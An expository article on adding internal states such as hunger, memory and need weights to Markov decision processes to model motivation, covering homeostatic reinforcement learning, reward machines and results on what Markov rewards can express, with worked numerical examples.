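# Adding internal agent states to Markov decision processes to model motivation

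## What does a standard Markov decision process leave out about motivation?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice: an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it acts again. The model underlies most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. An MDP in its usual form describes the world around the agent and attaches rewards to what happens there. It doesn't explain why the same meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Researchers have tried to explain this by adding variables for the agent's own condition, such as its energy reserves, its current priorities or what it already knows, and letting rewards depend on them.

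### The standard model

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the formal model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. One step later it receives a number, the reward r, and enters a new state s′. The transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance of each possible next state. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. As Sutton and Barto point out, this is a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

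The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the discounted total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

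v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

In words, a state is worth the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands.

A small example, with numbers from an exercise in the same chapter, illustrates the equation. An animal leaves its nest by one of two paths, and each round trip takes two steps. On the left path it finds one berry on the way out and none on the way back, and on the right path it finds none on the way out and two on the way back. If it always goes left, the Bellman equation gives v(nest) = 1 + γ[0 + γv(nest)], so v(nest) = 1/(1 − γ²). If it always goes right, the value is 2γ/(1 − γ²), so the right path is better whenever γ exceeds one half. At γ = 0.9 the values are about 5.3 for left and 9.5 for right. An animal with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so it goes left.

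To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions in the Bellman equation with a maximum. Solving that equation directly requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities and a lot of computation, so most agents learn approximate values from experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* (Barto, Singh and Lewis) gives the update as Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)], where b ranges over the next actions and α sets the speed of learning. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*).

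### Where the reward comes from

The writer of the berry example chose its rewards, which is normal practice. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) observe in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the designer of a model fixes its rewards in advance, which leaves open what counts as a reward for a living being. Barto (2012) makes the same point about the theory as a whole in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, noting that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function that turns states into numbers, whatever process lies behind it.

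A fixed reward works for a chess program because a win is always a win, but the value of a berry depends on how hungry the animal is. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes hunger and similar states as changing the reward value of the things an animal works for. In Yoshida and colleagues' account, the reward can even change sign, so that a portion of food is rewarding when it brings a hungry animal closer to balance but counts as a loss when it pushes a full animal further from it.

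Suppose the animal at the nest can use only one berry per trip. The second berry is then worth nothing, so the right path gives rewards of 0 and then 1, and the left path is better for every γ below 1. A modeller could account for this by changing the reward, but if the animal's appetite varies from trip to trip, no fixed reward is right, because knowing that the animal is at the nest is no longer enough to predict what the next berry will be worth. By Sutton and Barto's requirement, the state should then include hunger.

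The state in a Markov decision process can describe the agent's body. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans and whose only state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat and 1 for each can, whatever the charge level. The charge affects what the robot can safely do but doesn't change the reward for a can, and a model of motivation needs internal states that change how rewarding an outcome is.

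An experiment by Mollenauer (1971), described by Barto, shows that the body's condition can directly affect behavior. Rats learned to run down an alley for food. Those trained while hungry ran faster than those trained while well fed, but this might only mean that training while hungry produces faster runners. Mollenauer therefore trained another group hungry and tested it well fed, and these rats slowed down immediately. A learner whose state is only its position in the alley would keep running at the same speed until several less rewarding meals had lowered its value estimates. Adding hunger to the state is not quite enough either, because a learner with a separate table entry for each combination of position and hunger would have no experience of the alley when full. The rats behaved as if they already knew how being full changes the value of food. Yoshida and colleagues suggest studying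 learners roughly like this, which know how their internal state changes and what they prefer it to be but have to learn about the outside world.

Barto does not consider it a flaw that the theory assumes nothing about where reward comes from, because this has let engineers apply it to very different problems, each with its own assumptions. That seems right for engineering, but it leaves the hardest part of explaining behaviour, where reward comes from, outside the model.

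### Needs, drives and Hull

The oldest systematic answer comes from physiology. In 1932 Walter Cannon used the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its temperature, water and other conditions roughly steady despite disturbances. The value that a model treats the agent as trying to maintain is the set point. A need is a departure from it, and the drive, D, is a number that grows with the departure. (Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a recent theory, computes reward from exactly this number.)

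The American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on these ideas in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his theory, an animal in need becomes active, and whatever it does just before the need decreases becomes more likely in the same situation later. The basic reward is relief of need. Stimuli that regularly come before relief also become rewarding, which Hull called secondary reinforcement.

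Hull was unsure exactly what has to shrink for an animal to learn. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, a study based on Hull's unpublished notebooks, shows that Hull wavered in his 1943 book between the need itself and the "drive stimulus", meaning the local sensations, such as hunger pangs, that go with a drive. One problem was that food takes time to repair a deficit, so the animal learns even though the need is still there when it finishes eating. Hull's 1949 restatement, *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, tied reinforcement to a drop in the sensory signals characteristic of a need. Anyone who models hunger still has to choose between rewarding the change in the body and rewarding the body's signal of it.

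The 1949 version also quantified drive. In rats without food, drive rises roughly linearly for about three hours, levels off, rises again to a peak at about 59 hours, and then falls as starvation weakens the animal. Hull calculated the tendency to respond by multiplying drive by habit strength, the size of the food reward, and factors for signal intensity and reward delay. With zero drive the product is zero, so a fully sated rat should do nothing. But sated rats kept pressing levers for food. Gondra recounts that Hull explained this by supposing that other drives were still active and could energise the habit. Drive in this theory amplifies habits in general, unlike a reward function in which hunger raises the value of food but not of water.

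In their 1974 state-space approach, the animal-behaviour researchers Richard Sibly and David McFarland treated an animal's motivational condition as a point in a space with several dimensions, such as its food and water deficits, and behaviour as something that moves the point. This comes close to the modern idea of an internal state. Models in this tradition describe how an animal should correct a deviation, but they mostly leave out how it learns which things will correct it. Reinforcement learning offers a theory of that learning, if something supplies the reward.

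### Curiosity and the limits of need

By the 1950s psychologists had a good deal of evidence that relief of bodily need could not explain all motivation. Barto notes that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and that Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without earning food or water. Secondary reinforcement is a poor explanation for this behavior because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with being fed. A secondary reward also loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it, but exploration remains rewarding without that.

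One response was to add more drives to the list, such as a curiosity drive and a manipulation drive. Robert White objected in 1959 that this would stretch the concept of a drive beyond recognition. Exploration does not correct a deficit in the body's tissues, and it has no clear end point, as a meal does. An exploring animal also seems to seek out novelty, whereas a hungry one tries to end its hunger.

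Harlow had introduced the term intrinsic motivation for such behaviour in 1950. Psychologists usually define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate outcome such as a prize or a grade. Barto and colleagues note that all reward signals arise inside the agent, and that most depend on both internal and external conditions. The signal from food, for example, depends on the food and on how full the eater is. The distinction is therefore not the same as one between rewards from inside and rewards from outside. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal but extrinsic, because the hungry agent acts to get food and not for the sake of the activity. Barto concludes that rewards lie on a continuum, from those with an obvious and direct biological use to those whose use is remote and uncertain, with no clear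 dividing line. A broader usage is more convenient for models with internal states. In this usage, intrinsic reward means any reward computed inside the agent, whether for novelty or for relief of a need, as opposed to reward for an outside task.

### Moving the critic indoors

If reward depends on the body, it has to come from somewhere with access to the body. In the standard picture of reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment, and a "critic" in the environment scores what happens. Barto treats the agent as only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, though readers easily mistake it for the whole animal and the critic for an outside trainer. The agent's environment therefore includes the rest of the body. Barto divides it into an external environment, which is the world beyond the skin, and an internal environment, which contains the organism's own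 condition and the critic.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, even if the agent knows how it works. An animal cannot raise its blood sugar at will. It has to find food and eat, so its blood sugar is part of the learner's environment. The computation of reward is also part of the environment, because it defines the task, and a learner that could change it at will would no longer have a task to solve.

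This arrangement also separates rewards from reward signals, which people don't distinguish in everyday language. The berry is a reward in the ordinary sense, an object worth coming back for. The learner receives a reward signal, which the critic computes from the berry and the state of the body, so the signal can change while the berry stays the same. Barto therefore writes the state as a pair, one part internal to the organism and one part external (here h and x). The diagram shows where the reward signal arises but gives no formula for computing it, and models differ mainly in what they include in h.

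Many models include bodily needs, such as energy, water or temperature, in the internal state h. Barto calls these the "vegetative" side of the internal environment and contrasts them with an "informational" side made up of memories, beliefs and everything else the organism has learned. Acquired knowledge belongs in h because novelty and surprise depend on it. For example, a corridor is new only to an animal that has not been there. A 1957 experiment by William Dember and colleagues showed this effect in rats that could move freely between a loop with plain-looking walls and one with a more complex pattern. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop tended to switch to the complex one as they gained experience, even though the walls had not changed. Rats that first preferred the complex loop rarely switched to the simpler one.

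Value weights are the remaining kind of internal state. Aubret and colleagues report that the main way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward is a weighted sum. If those weights shift with the agent's condition, they too are part of h. In Qin Yang's innate-values-driven model, the agent generates its own needs weights, w. An experimenter can measure body temperature directly but can usually only infer such weights from choices. They also fit poorly with Sutton and Barto's rule, since an agent that sets its own weights has some control over what it will find rewarding.

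## How is an internal state added to an MDP, and is the result still an MDP?

To add hunger to a Markov decision process, a modeller replaces the state with an augmented state (x, h), where x is the agent's external state and h is its internal state. The modeller then writes one rule for how x changes, another for how h changes, and a reward that depends on h.

### The construction

With x′ and h′ for the values one step later, and a for the action, the transition probabilities take the form

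p(x′, h′ | x, h, a) = p(x′ | x, h, a) · q(h′ | h, x, a, x′)

The first factor describes the world and the second describes the body. They are coupled because each contains the other's variable. For example, eating at a berry patch raises an animal's energy, and an exhausted animal may fail to climb the hill where the berries grow. A modeller who wants to ignore the body's effect on the world drops h from the first factor.

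In the simplest version, the reward is a function r(h, h′) of the internal state before and after the step. For example, homeostatic reinforcement learning sets the reward to the amount by which drive falls. Places and objects then affect reward only through their effect on h.

The pair is Markov under two conditions. Given the current x, h and a, the chance of each x′ must not depend on anything earlier. And h must update from current quantities alone, meaning h, x, a and x′, perhaps with fresh random noise. To see why this is enough, write "past" for everything that happened before the current step. By the definition of conditional probability,

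P(x′, h′ | past, x, h, a) = P(x′ | past, x, h, a) · P(h′ | past, x, h, a, x′)

The first and second conditions let us delete "past" from the first and second factors, respectively. This leaves the product p · q above, so the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The reward r(h, h′) depends only on the current and next augmented states, which a standard MDP allows. The result is therefore an MDP, and the Bellman equation and Q-learning work as before with (x, h) in place of s.

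The condition on h is easy to break. Suppose a meal raises blood sugar three steps after the animal swallows it. The next blood sugar level then depends on what the animal did three steps ago, so location and blood sugar together are not a Markov state. The modeller can restore the Markov property by adding stomach contents to h. Hull's difficulty that food takes time to correct a deficit is, in this model, a variable missing from the state.

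### Hungry or sated

This example shows how much reward an agent can lose by not seeing h. An animal lives in one place, so x never changes, and h is either hungry or sated. Eating when hungry gives a reward of 1 and makes the animal sated. Eating when sated gives a reward of −1 and leaves it sated. Resting in either state gives a reward of 0, and the animal is hungry afterward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the animal starts hungry.

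If the animal can see h, its best policy is to eat when hungry and rest when sated. The Bellman equation gives

v(hungry) = 1 + 0.9 v(sated)
v(sated) = 0 + 0.9 v(hungry)

so v(hungry) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and v(sated) ≈ 4.74. No single change improves on this. Eating when sated would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 3.26, and resting when hungry would be worth 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74.

Now suppose the animal cannot see h and has no memory. Every step looks the same to it, so all it can do is eat with some fixed probability p. Eating leads to the sated state from either starting point and resting leads to the hungry state from either, so the two states differ only in what eating pays now. That difference is 2, and the animal eats with probability p, so v(hungry) − v(sated) = 2p. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for the hungry state gives

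v(hungry) = (p − 1.8p²)/(1 − 0.9) = 10p − 18p²

The maximum value is about 1.39, at p = 10/36 (about 0.28). The blind animal then earns roughly a quarter of what the other animal earns. It would earn 0 if it always rested and −8 if it always ate. Choosing at random with this p is better than either, although in a fully visible MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The blind animal earns 5.26 again if it can remember its last action. Eating always leaves it sated and resting always leaves it hungry, so one bit of memory is enough for it to know h exactly without a hunger signal.

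### Memory and motivation

That bit of memory is also an internal state, but of a different kind. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2025), written around 2002 and posted online much later, gives a standard treatment. Its agent is a finite-state controller, which has a small set of internal states for storing information about past observations. At each step, the controller moves to a new internal state based on the old one and the latest observation, then picks an action. The pair of world state and internal state is Markov, just as (x, h) is, but Aberdeen and Baxter define the pair's reward as the reward of the world state alone.

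You can tell the two kinds of internal variable apart by changing the variable at one step, holding the external states and actions fixed, and checking whether the rewards change. Making the animal sated changes the reward for its next meal from 1 to −1. That reward stays the same if you flip the animal's memory of its last action, though the animal may then make a worse choice.

An observer could not tell by watching whether an animal alternates between eating and resting because it feels hunger or because it remembers eating. An experimenter could find out by putting food directly into the animal's stomach while it rests. An animal that feels hunger would rest again, while one that relies on memory would eat and be worse off.

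Aberdeen and Baxter also found that controllers that started with small random settings failed to learn to use their internal states on non-trivial problems. Their method improves a controller by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its settings raise average reward. If the internal states do not yet record anything or affect the actions, changing what they record makes no difference to reward, and the gradient is zero. This difficulty is peculiar to memory and does not arise with hunger, which changes the reward whether or not the agent has learned to respond to it.

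Some variables affect what the agent can do, without directly affecting memory or reward. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has an example in which an agent can pass from a corridor into a certain room only if it has already visited the room with the key, and it earns a reward on entering. The agent's history determines whether it can enter, while the reward rule stays the same. But the reward can seem to depend on history, because the same step from the corridor earns it only some of the time. The same confusion is possible with animals. A weak animal may get less out of a berry patch because it can't reach the high branches, and a full one may get less because berries are worth less to it. In the notation above, h enters p for the weak animal and r for the full one.

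### Is it a real extension?

Formally, the augmented model is still an ordinary MDP. Each of its states is a pair, made up of an external state and an internal state, and any theorem about MDPs applies to it without change. The construction adds restrictions on which variables can affect which others.

The restrictions can greatly reduce the number of transition probabilities. A single MDP for an animal with 100 possible locations, 10 energy levels and 4 actions has 1,000 states, so a full transition table has 1,000 × 4 × 1,000 = 4 million entries. If energy does not affect movement, the table for the world has only 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries. A table for the body, in which the next energy level depends on the current level, the location and the action, has another 10 × 100 × 4 × 10 = 40,000. Together they have a fiftieth as many entries as the full table. If energy does affect movement,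 the world's table grows to 400,000 entries, and the total is about a ninth of the original.

Separating the body from its surroundings also lets parts of the model be reused when the surroundings change. An animal that moves to a new valley needs a new map, but its metabolism and the reward r(h, h′) stay the same. An undivided table doesn't show which entries describe the body, so a learner would have to start again.

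Leaving h unrestricted is risky because a modeller with enough hidden variables can reproduce almost any behaviour, including behaviour that has nothing to do with needs. The model amounts to a claim about motivation only once the modeller has specified what h contains, how it changes and how it enters the reward.

### What a reward on the original state cannot express

For some tasks, no reward on x can do the same job as h. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who wants a reward function that makes an agent carry out a given task. The reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each type, they prove that in some environments there are tasks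 that no such reward can express.

For some sets of acceptable policies, no Markovian reward makes exactly those policies optimal. The simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that picks the same action in both states is also optimal, even though it isn't acceptable. Another example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition, which is that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward only if it consists of every combination of the actions permitted in each state.

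The example of the hungry-or-sated animal fails this condition. It has one external state, so a reward on x can only make eating best, resting best, or both equally good. No such reward makes alternating between them the only optimal behaviour.

Enlarging the state removes the obstacle. If the state includes the agent's last direction on the grid as h, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the task. Abel and colleagues left history out of the reward because rewards that depend on entire histories are hard to learn from. An internal state is a compromise that lets the reward depend on a selected part of the history.

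These failures are common, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. More sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies only had to be better than all the others, not equally good. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a modeller with a small, fully known environment can check whether a task needs extra state.

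### The reward hypothesis

The background to this work is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) or over gambles between histories.

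Four of their five conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

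These four are enough to construct a kind of reward. One can give each history a utility u and define the reward for a new experience as the amount by which it raises u. But that reward may depend on the agent's entire history.

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on history. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but nothing else about it may change:

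u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if they can be represented by a reward and a discount that depend only on the latest experience. They also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The fifth condition fails if the histories omit hunger. For the animal in the example, let A be eating once and B be resting once. If the animal starts hungry, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. If a meal is added before each, A becomes eating twice, which is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and B becomes eating then resting, which is worth 1. The difference changes from 1 to −0.9, so γ(t) would have to be −0.9, which is outside the permitted range. Including h in the observations solves the problem, because eating while sated is then a different experience from eating while hungry and can have its own reward.

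Bowling and colleagues use the same fix for a case of risk aversion. An agent receives a random payment of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so its state must include the first payment.

Extra state helps only with the fifth condition. If preferences violate any of the other four, no reward represents them, however much history it takes into account. For example, an animal might gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk from predators below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals like this, which limit the average of a second quantity, can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward also rules out goals that an agent cannot compare and values with no common measure.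 A model that adds up hunger and thirst in one number therefore assumes an exchange rate between food and water in every condition of the body. That assumption may be reasonable for rats, but adding more variables to h does not justify it.

### Needs that look ahead by different amounts

A related result concerns agents with several objectives, which is the usual situation of an animal with several needs. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from an agent that can work or play at each step. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares about play mostly now. Work pays 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

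| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan of the four. Its best plan requires it to remember that it has already played.

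Pitis shows that the problem is general. Suppose we require the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to rank two options equally whenever every individual objective does, and not to change merely because time has passed. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no Markov reward on the original state can meet all three requirements. This conflict does not arise when the discount factors are equal.

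Giving the agent a weight for each objective fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's own discount factor (and divides by a common discount factor, which only changes the scale). After one round of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works. Each update uses only current quantities, so the weights are an internal state in the sense defined above.

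This justifies weights on needs without appealing to psychology, since even an ideally consistent agent would require them if its needs had different time horizons. But these weights follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on the body's condition. They also become extreme. After ten steps, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about 0.003, so the agent never plays again and its preferences on the first day determine what it does for the rest of its life. Pitis considers this a strong argument against strict consistency over long periods and proposes letting the weights drift back towards their current values. This would make them more like a need that returns, although Pitis's reason is fairness between earlier and later decision makers.

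### Reward machines

Researchers who program artificial agents have developed nearly the same construction for a different purpose. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to reward tasks that have stages. In its example, a robot should fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. When the robot reaches the office, it should receive a reward of 1 if it has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so its position alone doesn't determine the reward.

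A reward machine has a small set of states. Events in the environment, such as reaching the coffee machine, move the reward machine from one state to another, and its current state, u, determines which rewards apply. For the coffee task, it has a state for "no coffee yet", another for "has coffee", and an end state. The reward may not be Markov on x alone, but it is Markov on the pair (x, u). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

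The hungry-or-sated animal is a reward machine with two states. Eating when hungry gives a reward of 1 and makes the animal sated, eating when sated gives −1, and resting makes it hungry again. But a reward machine is narrower than the general construction. Its state does not affect how the environment changes, apart from ending the task, so it cannot represent an animal that gets too weak to climb. It also has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a place as an example of something it can't track, although visit counts are a common internal state in models of curiosity.

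The narrowness helps the agent learn. Because the agent knows how the machine works, it can take one real step and compute the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine state u. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences. In the same way, an animal that runs to food while hungry, and knows how fullness changes the value of food, can fill in the table entries for running to food while full. This would account for the immediate slowdown in Mollenauer's rats.

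### How little extra state is enough?

Every variable added to h multiplies the number of states an agent has to learn about, so it matters how few will do. Sometimes a single number is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study agents that want something other than the highest average return, for example a return close to a target. Such an agent needs to know how much it has already collected. They add a running total c, which they call stock, and update it by

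c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ at each step keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones, which the agent discounts from the present moment. The objectives include homeostatic regulation, in which the agent keeps several totals near their targets. For many of these objectives, no optimal policy depends only on the current x, but one does exist that depends only on x and c. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could finish with various specific scores depending on the starting value of c.

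If a policy uses accumulated reward as part of its state, the agent still needs reward information after it has stopped learning, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states in its title. An artificial agent that no longer receives this information could estimate it with a learned model of its rewards. Hunger doesn't raise this problem because an animal's body keeps supplying the signal.

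Sometimes an agent can act well using only a small part of a large internal state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) extends reward machines with a stack, a list on which the agent can add and remove items only at the top. An agent that has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route can put each move on the stack and then undo the moves in reverse order. A stack of up to ten moves in four directions has about 1.4 million possible contents, but the agent needs only the top item, which has four possible values, to choose its next step. The paper gives a test for whether the top few items are enough in a given task.

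*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for constructing an exact Markov state in one class of problems. In these problems, the agent sees part of the state, while a hidden part, the mode, affects its rewards. Each visible move rearranges the modes in a fixed way. The procedure first groups the modes that give the same immediate reward for every action. It then splits any group whose members end up in different groups after the same move, and repeats this until nothing more splits. The remaining groups, together with what the agent sees, form the smallest exact Markov state of this kind. In one test, the procedure reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward, transition or optimal value.

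The hungry-or-sated animal falls outside this class because eating takes both internal states to the same state instead of rearranging them. But the idea still applies, and older methods merge equivalent states in any MDP whose full state is known. If an animal's four highest energy levels lead to the same rewards now and after every later sequence of actions, a model can treat them as one level.

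Zhang and colleagues also prove that two processes with different hidden groups can produce identical records of observations, actions and rewards when the agent never tries the action that would tell them apart. To infer hidden motives from behaviour, an experimenter then has to intervene, for instance by returning the agent to a known condition and trying something else, because watching for longer doesn't help.

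### Putting the whole agent in the model

In all of these models h holds selected facts about the agent, and the learning algorithm itself stays outside. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, puts everything in. Thomas is exploring a speculative question, namely how one might improve the experiences of AI systems if they had any, and for that purpose needs a complete description of the agent as well as of its environment. The resulting model is the agent-environment process. At each time step:

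1. The environment enters a new state S, which depends on its previous state and the agent's previous action.
2. The agent receives a perception P, which is a function of S.
3. The agent's memory M changes, depending on its previous value and on P.
4. The agent acts, and the action is a function of M.

"Memory" here means everything about the agent that affects what happens later. For a typical learning program, it includes the current value estimates and the settings that determine the policy, so learning is a change in M. Thomas assumes that S and M are each Markov given their inputs, but notes that this excludes no systems. Any part of the past that still matters belongs in S or M by definition, just as the contents of the stomach belonged in h.

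The pair (S, M) is also Markov, but it forms a Markov chain rather than a decision problem because M already includes the rule that picks the action. The agent-environment process is therefore suited to describing an agent, while the augmented MDP is suited to working out what an agent with a given body should do.

Thomas also makes reward optional. The agent receives information from the environment only through perception, which may include a reward. Any such reward is a function of P, and therefore of S, but never of M, so a hunger level stored in M could change what the agent does but not the reward it receives. To model hunger as a change in reward, a modeller has to put the body in S, as part of the environment, which is also where Barto puts it. Novelty is harder to place because it depends on what the agent has learned, which is stored in M. A modeller can keep a second record of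 the agent's experience in S and compute a reward from it. Alternatively, the agent can compute its own novelty signal while updating M, but that signal then drives learning without counting as a reward in Thomas's sense.

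## How does homeostatic reinforcement learning turn bodily needs into reward?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for reducing its drive, and is the modern theory closest to Hull's. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed it in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and gave fuller proofs and simulations in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

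### The drive function

Let the internal state h be a list of N bodily quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature, and let h* be the list of their set points. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are constants that the modeller chooses. An action has an outcome K, the amount by which it changes each quantity, so that h′ = h + K. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

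r = D(h) − D(h′)

Drive is zero at the set point and positive everywhere else, so the same meal can be a gain for a hungry animal and a loss for a full one. When m = n = 2, drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues write the same formula with n and m swapped, so conditions on the exponents look reversed there.

The formula adds up deficits in different substances, so the units affect how much each deficit counts. If a modeller measures water in millilitres instead of litres, every water deficit becomes a thousand times larger and far outweighs the food deficit. Any single reward has to assume some relative weighting of needs, and here the choice of units sets it.

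### What a meal is worth

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2. With only one need, the drive is then the square of the deficit. The table gives the reward for food in several conditions.

| Food eaten | Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 unit | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 unit | 2 | 3 | 9.85 | 9.06 | 0.79 |
| 2 units | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
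| 3 units | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 units | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The same unit of food gives a reward of 5 to the hungrier animal and 3 to the less hungry one. Thirst reduces the food's reward to 0.79, because the water deficit dominates the sum and changing the food deficit barely changes the square root. At a food deficit of 2, doubling the meal raises the reward only from 3 to 4, and eating past the set point lowers it.

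These diminishing returns also make the agent averse to risk. At a deficit of 2, a guaranteed unit of food earns a reward of 3. A gamble with equal chances of zero or two units provides the same amount of food on average but earns an average reward of only 2.

Keramati and Gutkin's condition for all these effects is n > m > 1. With a single need, the drive equals the deficit raised to the power n/m, and this curve gets steeper as the deficit grows only if n is larger than m. The effect of thirst on food requires m > 1, because with m = 1 the drive is a plain sum and each need contributes separately. Euclidean distance satisfies only part of the condition. It makes needs compete, but an animal with one need would value each unit of food equally at every level of hunger. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which is an error for this formula, since a lone need would then make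 food less rewarding as hunger grew.)

In the reviews eLife published with Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, one reviewer objected to these free exponents. The theory is supposed to be normative, meaning that it derives behaviour from an objective the animal ought to pursue, and the reviewer thought that adjustable constants undermine this. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the exponents and the set points, which is plausible but doesn't provide their values. Any exponents in the permitted range give effects in the right direction, which is some protection against fitting the model to each result, but the sizes of the effects depend heavily on the exponents chosen.

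### Maximising reward minimises drive

The theory's main result is that an agent collecting as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, … for the drive after each step. The discounted reward over T steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + … + γ^(T−1)(D_(T−1) − D_T)

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. For example, D₁ appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

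total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)[D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−1)D_T] − γ^T D_T

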